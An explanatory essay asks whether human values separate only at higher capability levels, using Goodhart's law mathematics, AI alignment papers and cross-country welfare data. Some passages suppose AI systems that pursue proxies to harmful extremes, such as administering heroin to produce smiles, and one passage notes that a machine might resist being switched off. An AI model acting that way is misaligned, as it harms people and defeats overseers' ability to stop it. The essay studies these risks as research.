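# Do human values come apart only at capability levels we have not yet reached?

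## The claim and what would count against it

People value many things, including health, pleasure, knowledge, children, company and a sense of meaning. In ordinary life these tend to come together. Healthy people usually have more energy for their friends, and people with friends usually enjoy life more. The threshold claim is that the things people value co-vary (rise and fall together) across every state of the world that anyone has been able to bring about, and will stop doing so only at capability levels we have not yet reached. A capability level is the range of states that a person, a society or a machine can bring about, and the resources needed to do so.

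The threshold claim belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Theorists in the field worry that very powerful systems will act on goals that fit human values well enough only under familiar conditions. But much of the claim concerns people and the tools they already have, so the historical record is directly relevant to it.

Most of the claim appears in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future. People with very different worldviews now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought's explanation is that these goods are useful for almost any further aim. For example, a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, wants people to be healthy. So does someone who thinks a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied.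 Neither counts health as good in itself. Forethought predicts that this agreement "will likely break down in the future", as people run out of all-purpose improvements and learn to aim at very specific kinds of wellbeing. A life increasingly optimised for pleasure might become closer to undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Past some point, what each side considers an improvement makes things worse by the other side's standard.

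### Three statements in one

The threshold claim bundles together three statements:

1. The things people value co-vary today.
2. They would separate at higher capability levels.
3. They have not separated before.

Forethought argues that human values agree now and will separate later, but it does not claim that they have never separated before. One of its images even suggests that they have. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, which tells us little about where they will be after a hundred miles. But these walkers begin to separate with the first step, and the distance between them grows from there rather than starting at some later threshold.

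The word "only" therefore depends entirely on the statement about the past. If a historian found one clear case in which an older technology separated two goods that used to go together, there would be no threshold, because the process would already have been running for some time. Valued goods might still co-vary fairly well today, and greater powers might still make them diverge much more.

A counterexample needs two goods that people themselves valued, that went together under an older technology, and that a newer one allowed to separate. The choice between a late night and a good morning doesn't qualify, because people have always faced it and no technology caused it. This test also rules out some favourite illustrations, at least as their authors use them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, describes how the taste for sugar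 once led people to nourishing food and stopped doing so once they had "more technological options". The page presents this as a split between human desires and what natural selection favours, the passing on of genes, which people need never have valued. The example counts against the threshold claim only because people also care about their health.

A defender might answer that the past separations were small, or slow enough for customs to adapt. That could well be right, but it is a weaker claim about size and speed, and it concedes that human values have already separated at capability levels we have reached.

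### Alexander's essay and the "since 1800" reply

The statement about the past closes *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay Scott Alexander first posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in September 2018. The essay starts from the observation in Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) that even when two traits correlate strongly, the person with the most of one seldom has the most of the other. Alexander applies this to words. "Strength" covers grip strength, arm strength and much else. Since these go together, everyone can agree that Mike Tyson is stronger than an eighty-year-old woman. But when Tyson is compared with another very strong man, the word's meaning may not determine who is stronger, because one has the stronger arm and the other the stronger grip.

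Alexander thinks children learn "happiness" in the same way. A parent points to a millionaire with a loving family and calls him happy, then to a prisoner in chronic pain and calls him sad. Satisfaction with life, frequent good moods and a sense of meaning all fit these examples equally well, so the examples don't show which one the word means. Later the child hears of a Finn who rates life highly but feels little positive emotion, and of a Costa Rican with the reverse pattern (national rankings of happiness do differ roughly this way). The child will have an opinion about which of them is happier, and another child raised on the same examples may have the opposite opinion. The two could agree on 99.9 per cent of cases and never find out that they had learned different concepts.

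Alexander argues that moral theories follow the same pattern. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. He then follows each theory to its limit. Utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, religion to endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and rule-based morality to compulsory libertarianism. The essay compares the theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, where passengers don't need to know which line they are on, and then run to opposite ends of the map.

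Alexander noticed that this image had departed from the statistics. People with the strongest grip still have good arms, but by religious standards a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not just a worse outcome. The conflict also arises within a single person who has always tried to follow all the lines at once and now finds every destination repugnant. Alexander ties the point to capability in one place, saying that utilitarianism works well enough while it is hard to create and destroy people, but splits into rival and equally unattractive versions when it becomes easy. Alexander ends the essay relieved that "so far we have managed to stay in the area" where human concepts remain coherent.

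A reader on LessWrong, a forum that carries a copy of Alexander's essay, disputed the "so far" and wrote that the proper title would be "The Tails Coming Apart as a Metaphor for Earth since 1800". Factory farming, methadone and wireheading (stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly) all depend on modern technology and raise real moral questions that nobody faced a few centuries ago. Each new tool extends what people can do and so changes the situations that moral rules have to cover. Older rules still work among friends and neighbours but fail when people apply them to technology law or factory farms. The reader expected agreement to become harder with each decade.

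The reply gives only a rough history. It uses agreement between Jesuits and Confucians about the prudent man to illustrate the world before technology drove moralities apart. Yet Catholic orders quarrelled for about a century over whether Chinese converts could go on honouring their ancestors in Confucian rites, and Pope Clement XI forbade it in 1715. Technology did not cause that dispute, and moral views plainly diverged before 1800 for other reasons. The reply's modern examples are stronger. Forethought, in a passage about moral decline, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it killed over 70 billion land animals a year. For anyone who valued both affordable meat and decent treatment of animals, those two values diverged at a capability level well within what we have already reached.

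In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), the philosophers Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examine the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and the definition of brain death. They argue that in each case people became unsure which of their values applied, or how. This sounds very much like people discovering that values which agreed in familiar situations diverge in new ones.

Another commenter under Alexander's essay suggested that the present looks orderly because people venture cautiously beyond familiar situations, add to their moral code, and revise the old parts to fit. If so, today's agreement is partly the result of those revisions, and the fact that goods co-vary now is poor evidence that they never separated.

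### Statistical, causal and conceptual separation

So far "separate" has covered several different events, and a test of the threshold claim has to keep them apart.

Statistical separation occurs when the correlation between two goods weakens or vanishes across the states people observe. Height and basketball skill are an everyday example. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, so height clearly helps. But as Lewis points out, many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA.

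Causal separation of two goods occurs when it becomes possible to increase one without the other, or at the other's expense. For example, coffee's flavour used to come with wakefulness, but decaffeination lets people enjoy the flavour late in the evening and still sleep.

Conceptual separation occurs when people who agreed about ordinary cases disagree about a new one because they had valued or meant different things. For example, two friends may always agree about whether someone has read a novel until a third friend listens to the audiobook. One says that counts because she cares about knowing the story, but the other disagrees because he had always meant the work of reading.

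In the audiobook example, the difference in values seems to exist before a case exposes it, and Alexander describes moral disagreement the same way, but this may not always be so. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a philosophical article on brain death and reproductive autonomy, argues that the moral implications of these concepts took shape through their interplay with new medical technology. On that view, people sometimes form new values and then disagree about them.

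Two strongly correlated things may still be causally separable, because a correlation describes only the states that existing methods produce, and a new technology can produce different ones. Suppose that the flavour of a cup of coffee and the caffeine in it both depend only on how much coffee went into it. Across all the cups anyone has drunk, the two would be perfectly correlated because the bean contains both, but this would not show whether a chemist could remove the caffeine and leave the flavour.

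Two things can stay highly correlated after it becomes possible to separate them. If one cup of coffee in fifty is decaffeinated, and the standard deviation of cup strength is half the average, the correlation between flavour and caffeine is still about 0.95, even though anyone who wants one without the other can have it. Similarly, health, income and contentment could rise together in national statistics even if they can already be separated causally, because few people have used the separation or because it affects only some of them. A correlation can also weaken without any change in technology. For example, height is a much poorer guide to skill among professional players than in the general population.

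### What depends on the answer

Developers train AI systems on the record of human life to date. If the threshold claim is true, whatever is good in one respect in that record is mostly good in the others. A system that had learned to pursue only one of these goods, or a measurable proxy for them, would then behave much like a system that had learned to pursue them all, and it would look well aligned until its capabilities grew.

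Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts this semi-formally. Let *V* be what people truly value, with zero as the value of never running the system, and let *U* be the goal the system pursues. While the system chooses from a small set of policies, the policy with the highest *U* has *V* above zero. When it chooses from a larger set, the policy with the highest *U* has *V* below zero. The goal is the same in both cases and only the menu has grown. In the entry's example, a weak system whose goal is to produce smiles can do so only by being useful to people, while a stronger one can administer heroin. (This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a stand-in to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target.)

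The entry also compares the evidence to random draws from a barrel, which give statistical guarantees about further draws from that barrel but none about draws from a different one. Taken alone, that would be an argument against learning anything from experience. Arbital concedes this, noting that nobody doubts that electrons will weigh the same next year. Distrusting the inference requires a specific reason to think that the barrels differ, and the wider menu of options is meant to be that reason.

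In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares testing an AI system's values to observing early humans. An observer could suppose that humans care about reproduction as such, or that they care about other things that happen to lead to it and will one day invent birth control. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more children, so seeing this happen favours neither. Soares thinks helpful behaviour from an AI system today likewise doesn't show which kind of theory is right. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two theories make different predictions, and some of these may appear early. For example, an observer who saw how greedily people ate honeycomb might have guessed that they had a sweet tooth.

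If the threshold claim is true of human values, there are no past cases to show which goods are likely to separate first or what it looks like when they do. If the claim is false, such cases exist, and studying them would show which kinds of link between goods break easily and whether people managed to restore them. The cases would not show that more powerful technology is safe. They might suggest the reverse, since a tool of modest power that separated two goods gives some reason to expect stronger tools to do the same.

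### Four questions for each technology

To compare such cases, one can put the same questions to each:

1. What joined the goods before?
2. What did the technology change?
3. What happened to each good afterwards?
4. Did anything rejoin them?

The link may have been a fact of biology, a high price, a law or a custom, and each kind of link can be broken in a different way. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six mechanisms by which technology alters moral beliefs and practices. Most obviously, it adds options, which create new trade-offs between values. It also makes some choices easier or harder, and it can remove a trade-off. In their example, a person who might once have had to choose between one friend's birthday and another's retirement party can now go to both because of cars and good public transport.

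Following each good separately matters because public argument is an unreliable sign of what has happened to them. Nickel and colleagues observe that moral routines can change quietly, and that the mere possibility of a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it.

The mobile phone, which Danaher and Sætra also discuss, shows how the questions work. When telephones were wired, a person who left the house was both free to move about and out of reach. The mobile phone separated the two by letting people take calls anywhere. Freedom of movement did not decrease and probably increased, since people could now go out while expecting a call. Being left alone became harder, because people who choose to be out of reach now have to explain themselves. Later changes partly restored the link between going out and being left alone. Phones acquired silent modes, and since 2017 French law has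 required larger firms to negotiate with their staff over a right to disconnect from work.

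## When correlated goods separate: the mathematics

Suppose that two goods, *X* and *Y*, follow a bivariate normal distribution across some population. Each good on its own then has the familiar bell curve, and one number, the correlation *r*, describes how closely the two go together. In standard units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the average of *Y* among people with an amount *x* of *X* is

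E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] = *rx*.

With *r* = 0.9, people who are 4 standard deviations above the mean on *X* average 3.6 above it on *Y*. About one person in 31,600 reaches 4, and about one in 6,300 reaches 3.6. Imperfect correlation alone therefore causes little loss of *Y*, since anyone who searched a large population for the highest *X* and ignored *Y* would still find someone whose *Y* was exceptional.

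Even when *X* and *Y* are correlated, the person with the most *X* will usually not have the most *Y*. Lewis uses a toy model to show why. In the model, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are normally distributed. The two traits are independent, so there is no trade-off between them. The correlation between intelligence and wealth is 0.71, so people 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence average only 2.8 above it in wealth. People 4 standard deviations above the mean in wealth are typically about 2.8 above it in each trait, which makes them very intelligent, but less so than some other people.

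### Tail dependence

Tail dependence measures how far two quantities stay together at the extremes. Take the top 1 per cent of people on *Y* and find the share who are also in the top 1 per cent on *X*. Then do the same with the top 0.1 per cent, the top 0.01 per cent and so on. The limit of these shares is the coefficient of tail dependence, which Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, write as

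λ = lim P(*X* is in its top 1 − *u* | *Y* is in its top 1 − *u*), as *u* approaches 1.

For a normal pair with *r* below 1, λ is zero, but the shares fall very slowly. With *r* = 0.9, about 54 per cent of the top hundredth on one good are also in the top hundredth on the other. For the top millionth, the overlap is still about 26 per cent, compared with one in a million by chance. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, a paper on the same statistics in finance, also warns that some dependence can remain in the tails when λ is zero.

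A shared cause can keep the tails together, but only under certain conditions. Malevergne and Sornette model the return on a share as a multiple β of the market's return plus noise that affects only that share. If the market's return has a normal or exponential distribution, λ is zero whatever the noise looks like. It can be positive if the market's return has a power-law tail, in which doubling the size of an event divides its frequency by a roughly constant factor, so that enormous events stay possible. When the market and the noise both follow Student's *t* distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and σ is the scale of the noise relative to the market,

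λ = 1 / (1 + (σ/β)^ν).

For example, λ is 0.89 when β = 1, σ = 0.5 and ν = 3. *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* gives the general condition that the tail of the shared factor must be no thinner than that of the noise.

The same may hold for the things people value. A large war can destroy health, income and companionship across a whole country in a year, and few good events are as large or as widely shared. If so, valued goods would stay correlated at their lowest levels but not at their highest.

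Goods can also stay together because one leads to the next. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, a blog essay, gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger. His bodybuilding titles made him a celebrity, his celebrity got him film roles, and those roles later helped him become governor of California. Someone who treated these achievements as independent would not expect anyone to have all of them.

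### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The repugnant destinations in Alexander's essay must have some other cause, because in the normal case more *X* always means more *Y* on average.

A proxy is a quantity, simpler or easier to measure, that someone pursues in place of what they value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

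- **Regressional Goodhart** is the drop from 4 to 3.6. People who select for a high score also select for whatever error the score contains.
- **Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection leads to states unlike those in which people observed the relationship. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.
- **Causal Goodhart** occurs when the intervention itself breaks the link. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, their scores on one test may say less about their scores on another.
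- **Adversarial Goodhart** requires other people with aims of their own, like the villagers in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It also has no threshold, since the shortfall is a tenth of *x* at both 1 and 4 standard deviations.

The threshold claim therefore needs something like extremal Goodhart. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of it, the goal follows one formula while the proxy is below some level *a* and a different formula above it. In this model, the threshold claim is that *a* lies beyond every state anyone has reached. Observations from below *a* can't show where *a* is, or whether it exists.

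### When the error has a heavy tail

A proxy can also stop working without any change of regime, if its errors are large enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. Their results depend on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how likely very large errors are.

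Suppose an option's proxy score is its goal value, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an independent error, and only options scoring at least 100 are selected. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 100, while one with a goal value of 1 needs only 99. If the error is normally distributed, an error of at least 99 is far more likely than one of at least 100, so nearly all the selected options have goal values close to 1. If the error is exponential, good options keep a fixed advantage however strict the selection becomes, and the average goal value levels off. If the error follows a power law, an error of at least 99 is hardly more likely than one of at least 100, so good options lose their advantage and the selected options' goal values are close to those of a random sample. As selection gets stricter under a power law, the average goal value first rises, then falls back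 to, but not below, its level without selection.

The goal can end up below its ordinary average only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this kind of dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and define four outcomes.

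| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection | A case in which it happens |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and goal stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal with an independent, thinner-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation among the selected options vanishes, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error, with more variance in the goal |
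| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, with an independent exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | The goal approaches its minimum | Exponential goal, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is low |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among the top options turns negative.)

In the benign outcome, the correlation vanishes even though selecting for higher proxy scores keeps improving the goal. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold *m* is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, raising the threshold by one point raises the average goal by about 0.8 points, however high the threshold already is. The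 correlation shrinks only because the selected options have similar proxy scores.

For heavier-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule of thumb. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, people should select no fewer than the top 49 per cent of options, and if it is 0.99, no fewer than the top 14 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, relying on a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 was almost harmless, so the correlation alone isn't enough to work out how selective people can safely be.

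El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation in which a recommendation algorithm gradually shifts its user's tastes and the proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest proxy score got only 986 on that goal. The researchers don't treat this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that even when a proxy correlates well with a goal across ordinary options, the option with the highest proxy score can be a very poor choice.

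Applying any of this to human values would require knowing the tails of the distribution, where ordinary life provides few observations. Two goods with a correlation of 0.9 across every state so far could still belong in any row of the table.

### Goods that compete for a budget

So far the goods have separated because of noise. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, they separate because of scarcity.

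In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, but it also uses more of a shared, limited resource. Each feature has a lowest possible value. Someone gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine changes the world, always staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

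Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed part of the budget to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four, and users' limited attention sets the budget. When the system optimized a proxy made of any two of them, the total rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

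The proof doesn't depend on past correlations between features. Even if two features have risen together in every past state, perhaps because the budget still allowed both to increase, the machine will trade one for the other as soon as that raises the proxy. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this is one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure (meaning that a process searches hard and widely for states that score high on its target).

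The model assumes that lowering any feature frees resources for the others, which isn't true of everything people value. Before anyone could decaffeinate coffee, a drinker who gave up the caffeine lost the flavour too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore describes goods that people can already trade against each other. It doesn't cover how a technology makes them tradable, which is mostly what the threshold claim is about.

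An omitted feature may hardly matter, even at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when real harm follows, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, it requires that, for any standard, moving far enough from the present in any direction leads to a world that either falls below that standard or needs more resources than are available. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any one proxy that omits something eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

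Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. If the omitted feature has a fairly high floor, it stops falling before much harm occurs, and pursuing the proxy may even leave people better off. It is too strong because it excludes every value function with a worst possible level, even though a proxy can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

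Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every affordable state where value is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

Maximising the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. Actual Balance also requires much weaker assumptions about value than Compactness does, since it needs only that states can be ranked from better to worse, not that value can be measured in units.

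Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already sends the omitted features to their minimum and the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. But this makes the condition easy to apply. For any good that a proxy leaves out, one can ask whether a world with as little of it as possible, and as much as possible of everything else, would be worse than ours. For some goods, it plainly would be. Neth's results concern only where the process ends, not how long it takes or how much good it does on the way.

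### A worked example with two goods

Neth illustrates all this with happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, value is *x* + *y*, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a good takes twice as much of the budget as the one before. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone decides to maximise happiness alone. The table shows what happens if they use the spare budget before taking any from beauty.

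| Happiness | Beauty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first happiness rises and beauty stays constant, so the proxy works very well. Once the spare budget runs out, each further gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the trade-off gets steadily worse. Gaining the last 0.08 of happiness reduces beauty by one unit. The best feasible state is (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64, and the path ends far from it.

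Whether the same policy does more good than harm depends on where it starts. From (2, 2), which is worth 4, it still ends at 4.25, a slight gain. Minimal Balance holds here, but Actual Balance doesn't.

Neth keeps the budget at 20. The following variations are not in the paper. The budget would grow if technology made both goods cheaper. With a budget of *B*, maximising happiness alone yields log₂(*B* − 1) units of happiness and no beauty. Once *B* is above 65, this is worth more than the original 6. A sufficiently capable society could therefore ignore beauty and still be better off than when it started, although it would do much worse than under a balanced policy, which reaches about 10 at *B* = 65.

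Now let value be the product *xy* instead of the sum. This suits goods that are worth little without each other, such as books and the ability to read. The starting point (3, 3) is worth 9. Maximising happiness alone still drives beauty to zero, so the result is worth zero whether the budget is 20, 65 or a billion.

The last case uses the sum and the budget of 20 again, but a law or custom prevents beauty from falling below 2. Maximising happiness now leads to (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as the start, so pursuing the target no longer causes harm even though it is as one-sided as before.

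So whether goods separate, and whether that matters, depends not just on capability but also on which trades the constraint allows, what people choose to maximise, and how the goods combine. In this example, the goods begin to separate when the spare budget runs out, which could happen at any level of technology. More capability then reduces the resulting loss if the values of the goods add together, but makes no difference if each good is worthless without the other.

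### Proxies that are almost right

Leaving out beauty altogether is a crude mistake, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that are almost right. It mathematically tests value fragility, the thesis that intense optimisation for slightly wrong values yields a world of little value. The paper defines a proxy as catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power drives expected human value to the lowest level of any state, regardless of the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. Its three main results rest on different assumptions.

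In the first, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the machine both score each state between 0 and 1. Testing guarantees that the two disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If people give no state a perfect 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β allows a single disagreement. For example, a machine controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of positions. It agrees with people about three of these, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If people give some states a perfect score and use at least three different scores in total, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all the perfect states and one more, so the test can allow somewhat more disagreement and still rule it out.

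The second result concerns a world that varies continuously within fixed limits. Both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. Testing now guarantees that the two functions are within some tolerance of each other except on a small fraction of states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however strict the test. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the true value function at its worst state. The test almost never samples the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser finds it.

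In their third result, the machine's proxy includes every feature that people care about and rewards more of each, but may weigh them differently. If the set of possible states is bounded, the worst such a proxy can do is lead to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise without another falling. In Neth's example this is the corner (4.25, 0), so a proxy that counts both goods can do as much damage as one that ignores beauty.

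But a proxy that is a weighted sum of the two goods leads to the corner only if it counts happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty. Counting happiness twice as heavily gives a state worth 6.47, close to the best possible. Even counting it four times as heavily gives a state worth 6, no worse than the start. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. They also describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural.

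*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches the broader conclusion that, under its conditions, nearly any fixed goal that judges only outcomes becomes catastrophic when the agent is capable enough, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With the same goal, an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree does valuable work. The paper defines "catastrophic" by comparing two cases. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal might rearrange the whole world. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two cases.

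This is the closest the mathematics comes to the threshold claim, but it depends heavily on assuming that the present is worth far more than what a competent agent with a random goal would produce. Marklund and colleagues picture nearly all outcomes as worth about zero, and a few as very valuable or very harmful. If value is more like the sum in Neth's example, a one-sided outcome in a rich enough world can still be better than the present.

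### Changing the proxy, stopping early and quantilizers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person works out which feature currently gives the most value for its cost and which gives the least, and the machine then trades only between these two. In Neth's example, at (4, 2), a little extra budget produces four times as much beauty as happiness, so the machine should trade some happiness for beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best state, given Compactness and smooth, well-behaved value and cost functions. In a related procedure, they also require the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

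Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. It requires measuring every feature at some point and knowing how much each contributes to value. People use proxies because they can't do this.

Stopping early requires less, because someone only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse. In the table above, they would halt the process soon after 6.58. Neth finds this plausible for public policy but lists several obstacles. Harm may appear only after a delay, people may be unable to tell whether the proxy or some unrelated event caused it, and a machine might resist being switched off.

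*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody knows the tail of the error's distribution. The paper calls for a limit on optimisation with a safety margin, but the same ignorance makes it hard to say where the limit should be. A limit could also stop optimisation too soon. In numerical calculations by El-Mhamdi and Hoang with a log-normal error, the average value of the true goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before, though they caution that this result may be unreliable.

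Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This makes any given option at most 1/*q* times as likely as it would be in a random pick from all of them. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous and happens to have the highest score. A maximiser is certain to choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

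This works well against a rare spike if there are many other options. With only four railway switch positions, picking at random from the top half still causes a collision half the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's selection rule is also a quantilizer under another name, since it picks at random from the top-scoring share of options. If the error follows a power law, making *q* smaller eventually erases the gains.

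A quantilizer is also little help when most of the high-scoring options share the same fault. In Neth's example, every state with happiness above 4 is worth less than the starting state, which has a value of 6. If the options are spread evenly over the feasible states, those above 4 make up the top 2 per cent by happiness, and a quantilizer that picks from them will sacrifice beauty every time.

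## Income, health, schooling and leisure across countries

People in rich countries live longer and spend more years at school than people in poor ones. This is the best evidence that the things people value tend to rise and fall together today. To test how far the pattern goes, Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, length of life and equality into one measure of welfare and compared it with GDP per person, the usual measure of average income.

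### A lottery over lives

Jones and Klenow imagine a man who is about to live a whole life in some country without knowing whose. He may be rich or poor, overworked or idle, and he may die young. They call him Rawls, after the philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar device to think about justice. They then ask how far consumption in the United States would have to fall for him to find a random life there only as attractive as a random life in, say, France. If it would have to fall to 90 per cent of its actual level, French welfare is 90 per cent of American welfare.

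In the simplest version, the value of a random life is

*U* = *e* × (*ū* + log *c* + *v*(ℓ) − σ²/2),

where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v*(ℓ) is the value of leisure and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The part in brackets is called flow utility, and it is the value of an average year. Consumption enters as a logarithm because an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who already has a lot. Inequality lowers the average for the same reason. The constant *ū* sets how much it is worth to be alive at all, and Jones and Klenow choose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million.

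If λ is a country's welfare as a share of American welfare, and Δ means that country's figure minus the American one, then

log λ = (Δ*e*/*e*ᵤₛ) × flow utility + Δlog *c* + Δ*v*(ℓ) − ½Δσ².

The four terms give the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality.

Jones and Klenow's main measure multiplies the value of a year of life by life expectancy, so lost years count for less where life is poor. Life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa, yet short lives lower measured welfare less in Malawi than in South Africa. Jones and Klenow admit that this seems extreme. American welfare is 106 times Malawi's on this measure, but 796 times if they value the missing years at the American rate. The measured gap between two countries therefore depends heavily on how one combines the goods, even when nobody disputes the data.

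### France and the United States

In 2005, French GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 per cent. But life expectancy was 80.1 years in France, compared with 77.4 in the United States. The French also worked less, averaging 535 hours a year per person (counting children and pensioners), compared with 877 for Americans. Consumption and working hours were both more equally distributed in France.

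The table starts from GDP and adds one good at a time, using the full version of the calculation, which draws on household surveys.

| What the comparison includes | France, with the United States at 100 |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 |
| Only the part of GDP that people consume | 58 |
| Longer lives | 67 |
| Shorter working hours | 73 |
| More equal consumption | 81 |
| More equal working hours | 92 |

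(Consumption is 58 here and not 60 because the full calculation weights age groups differently.)

France therefore almost catches up with the United States, even though its people consumed much less, because they lived longer, had more free time and shared consumption more equally. Someone who knew only that Americans consumed more would have guessed wrongly about which country did better on those other three measures.

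### The correlation with income

Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and GDP per person, both in logarithms. With cruder data for 152 countries, the correlation was 0.96. Yet the median gap between a country's welfare and its income, each relative to the United States, was about 35 per cent. Under other assumptions about the value of life, leisure and risk, the median gap ranged from roughly 30 to 45 per cent.

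Both results can be true because a gap of 35 per cent is small in a sample where the richest country had more than 64 times the income of the poorest.

The 0.98 correlation between income and welfare overstates how closely separate goods go together, because the welfare measure includes consumption, which closely follows income. The correlation also comes mostly from the difference between poor and rich countries. Ten economies in Jones and Klenow's selection for 2007 had more than half the American income: the United States, France, Sweden, Japan, Norway, Germany, Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Among these ten, the correlation works out to only about 0.2.

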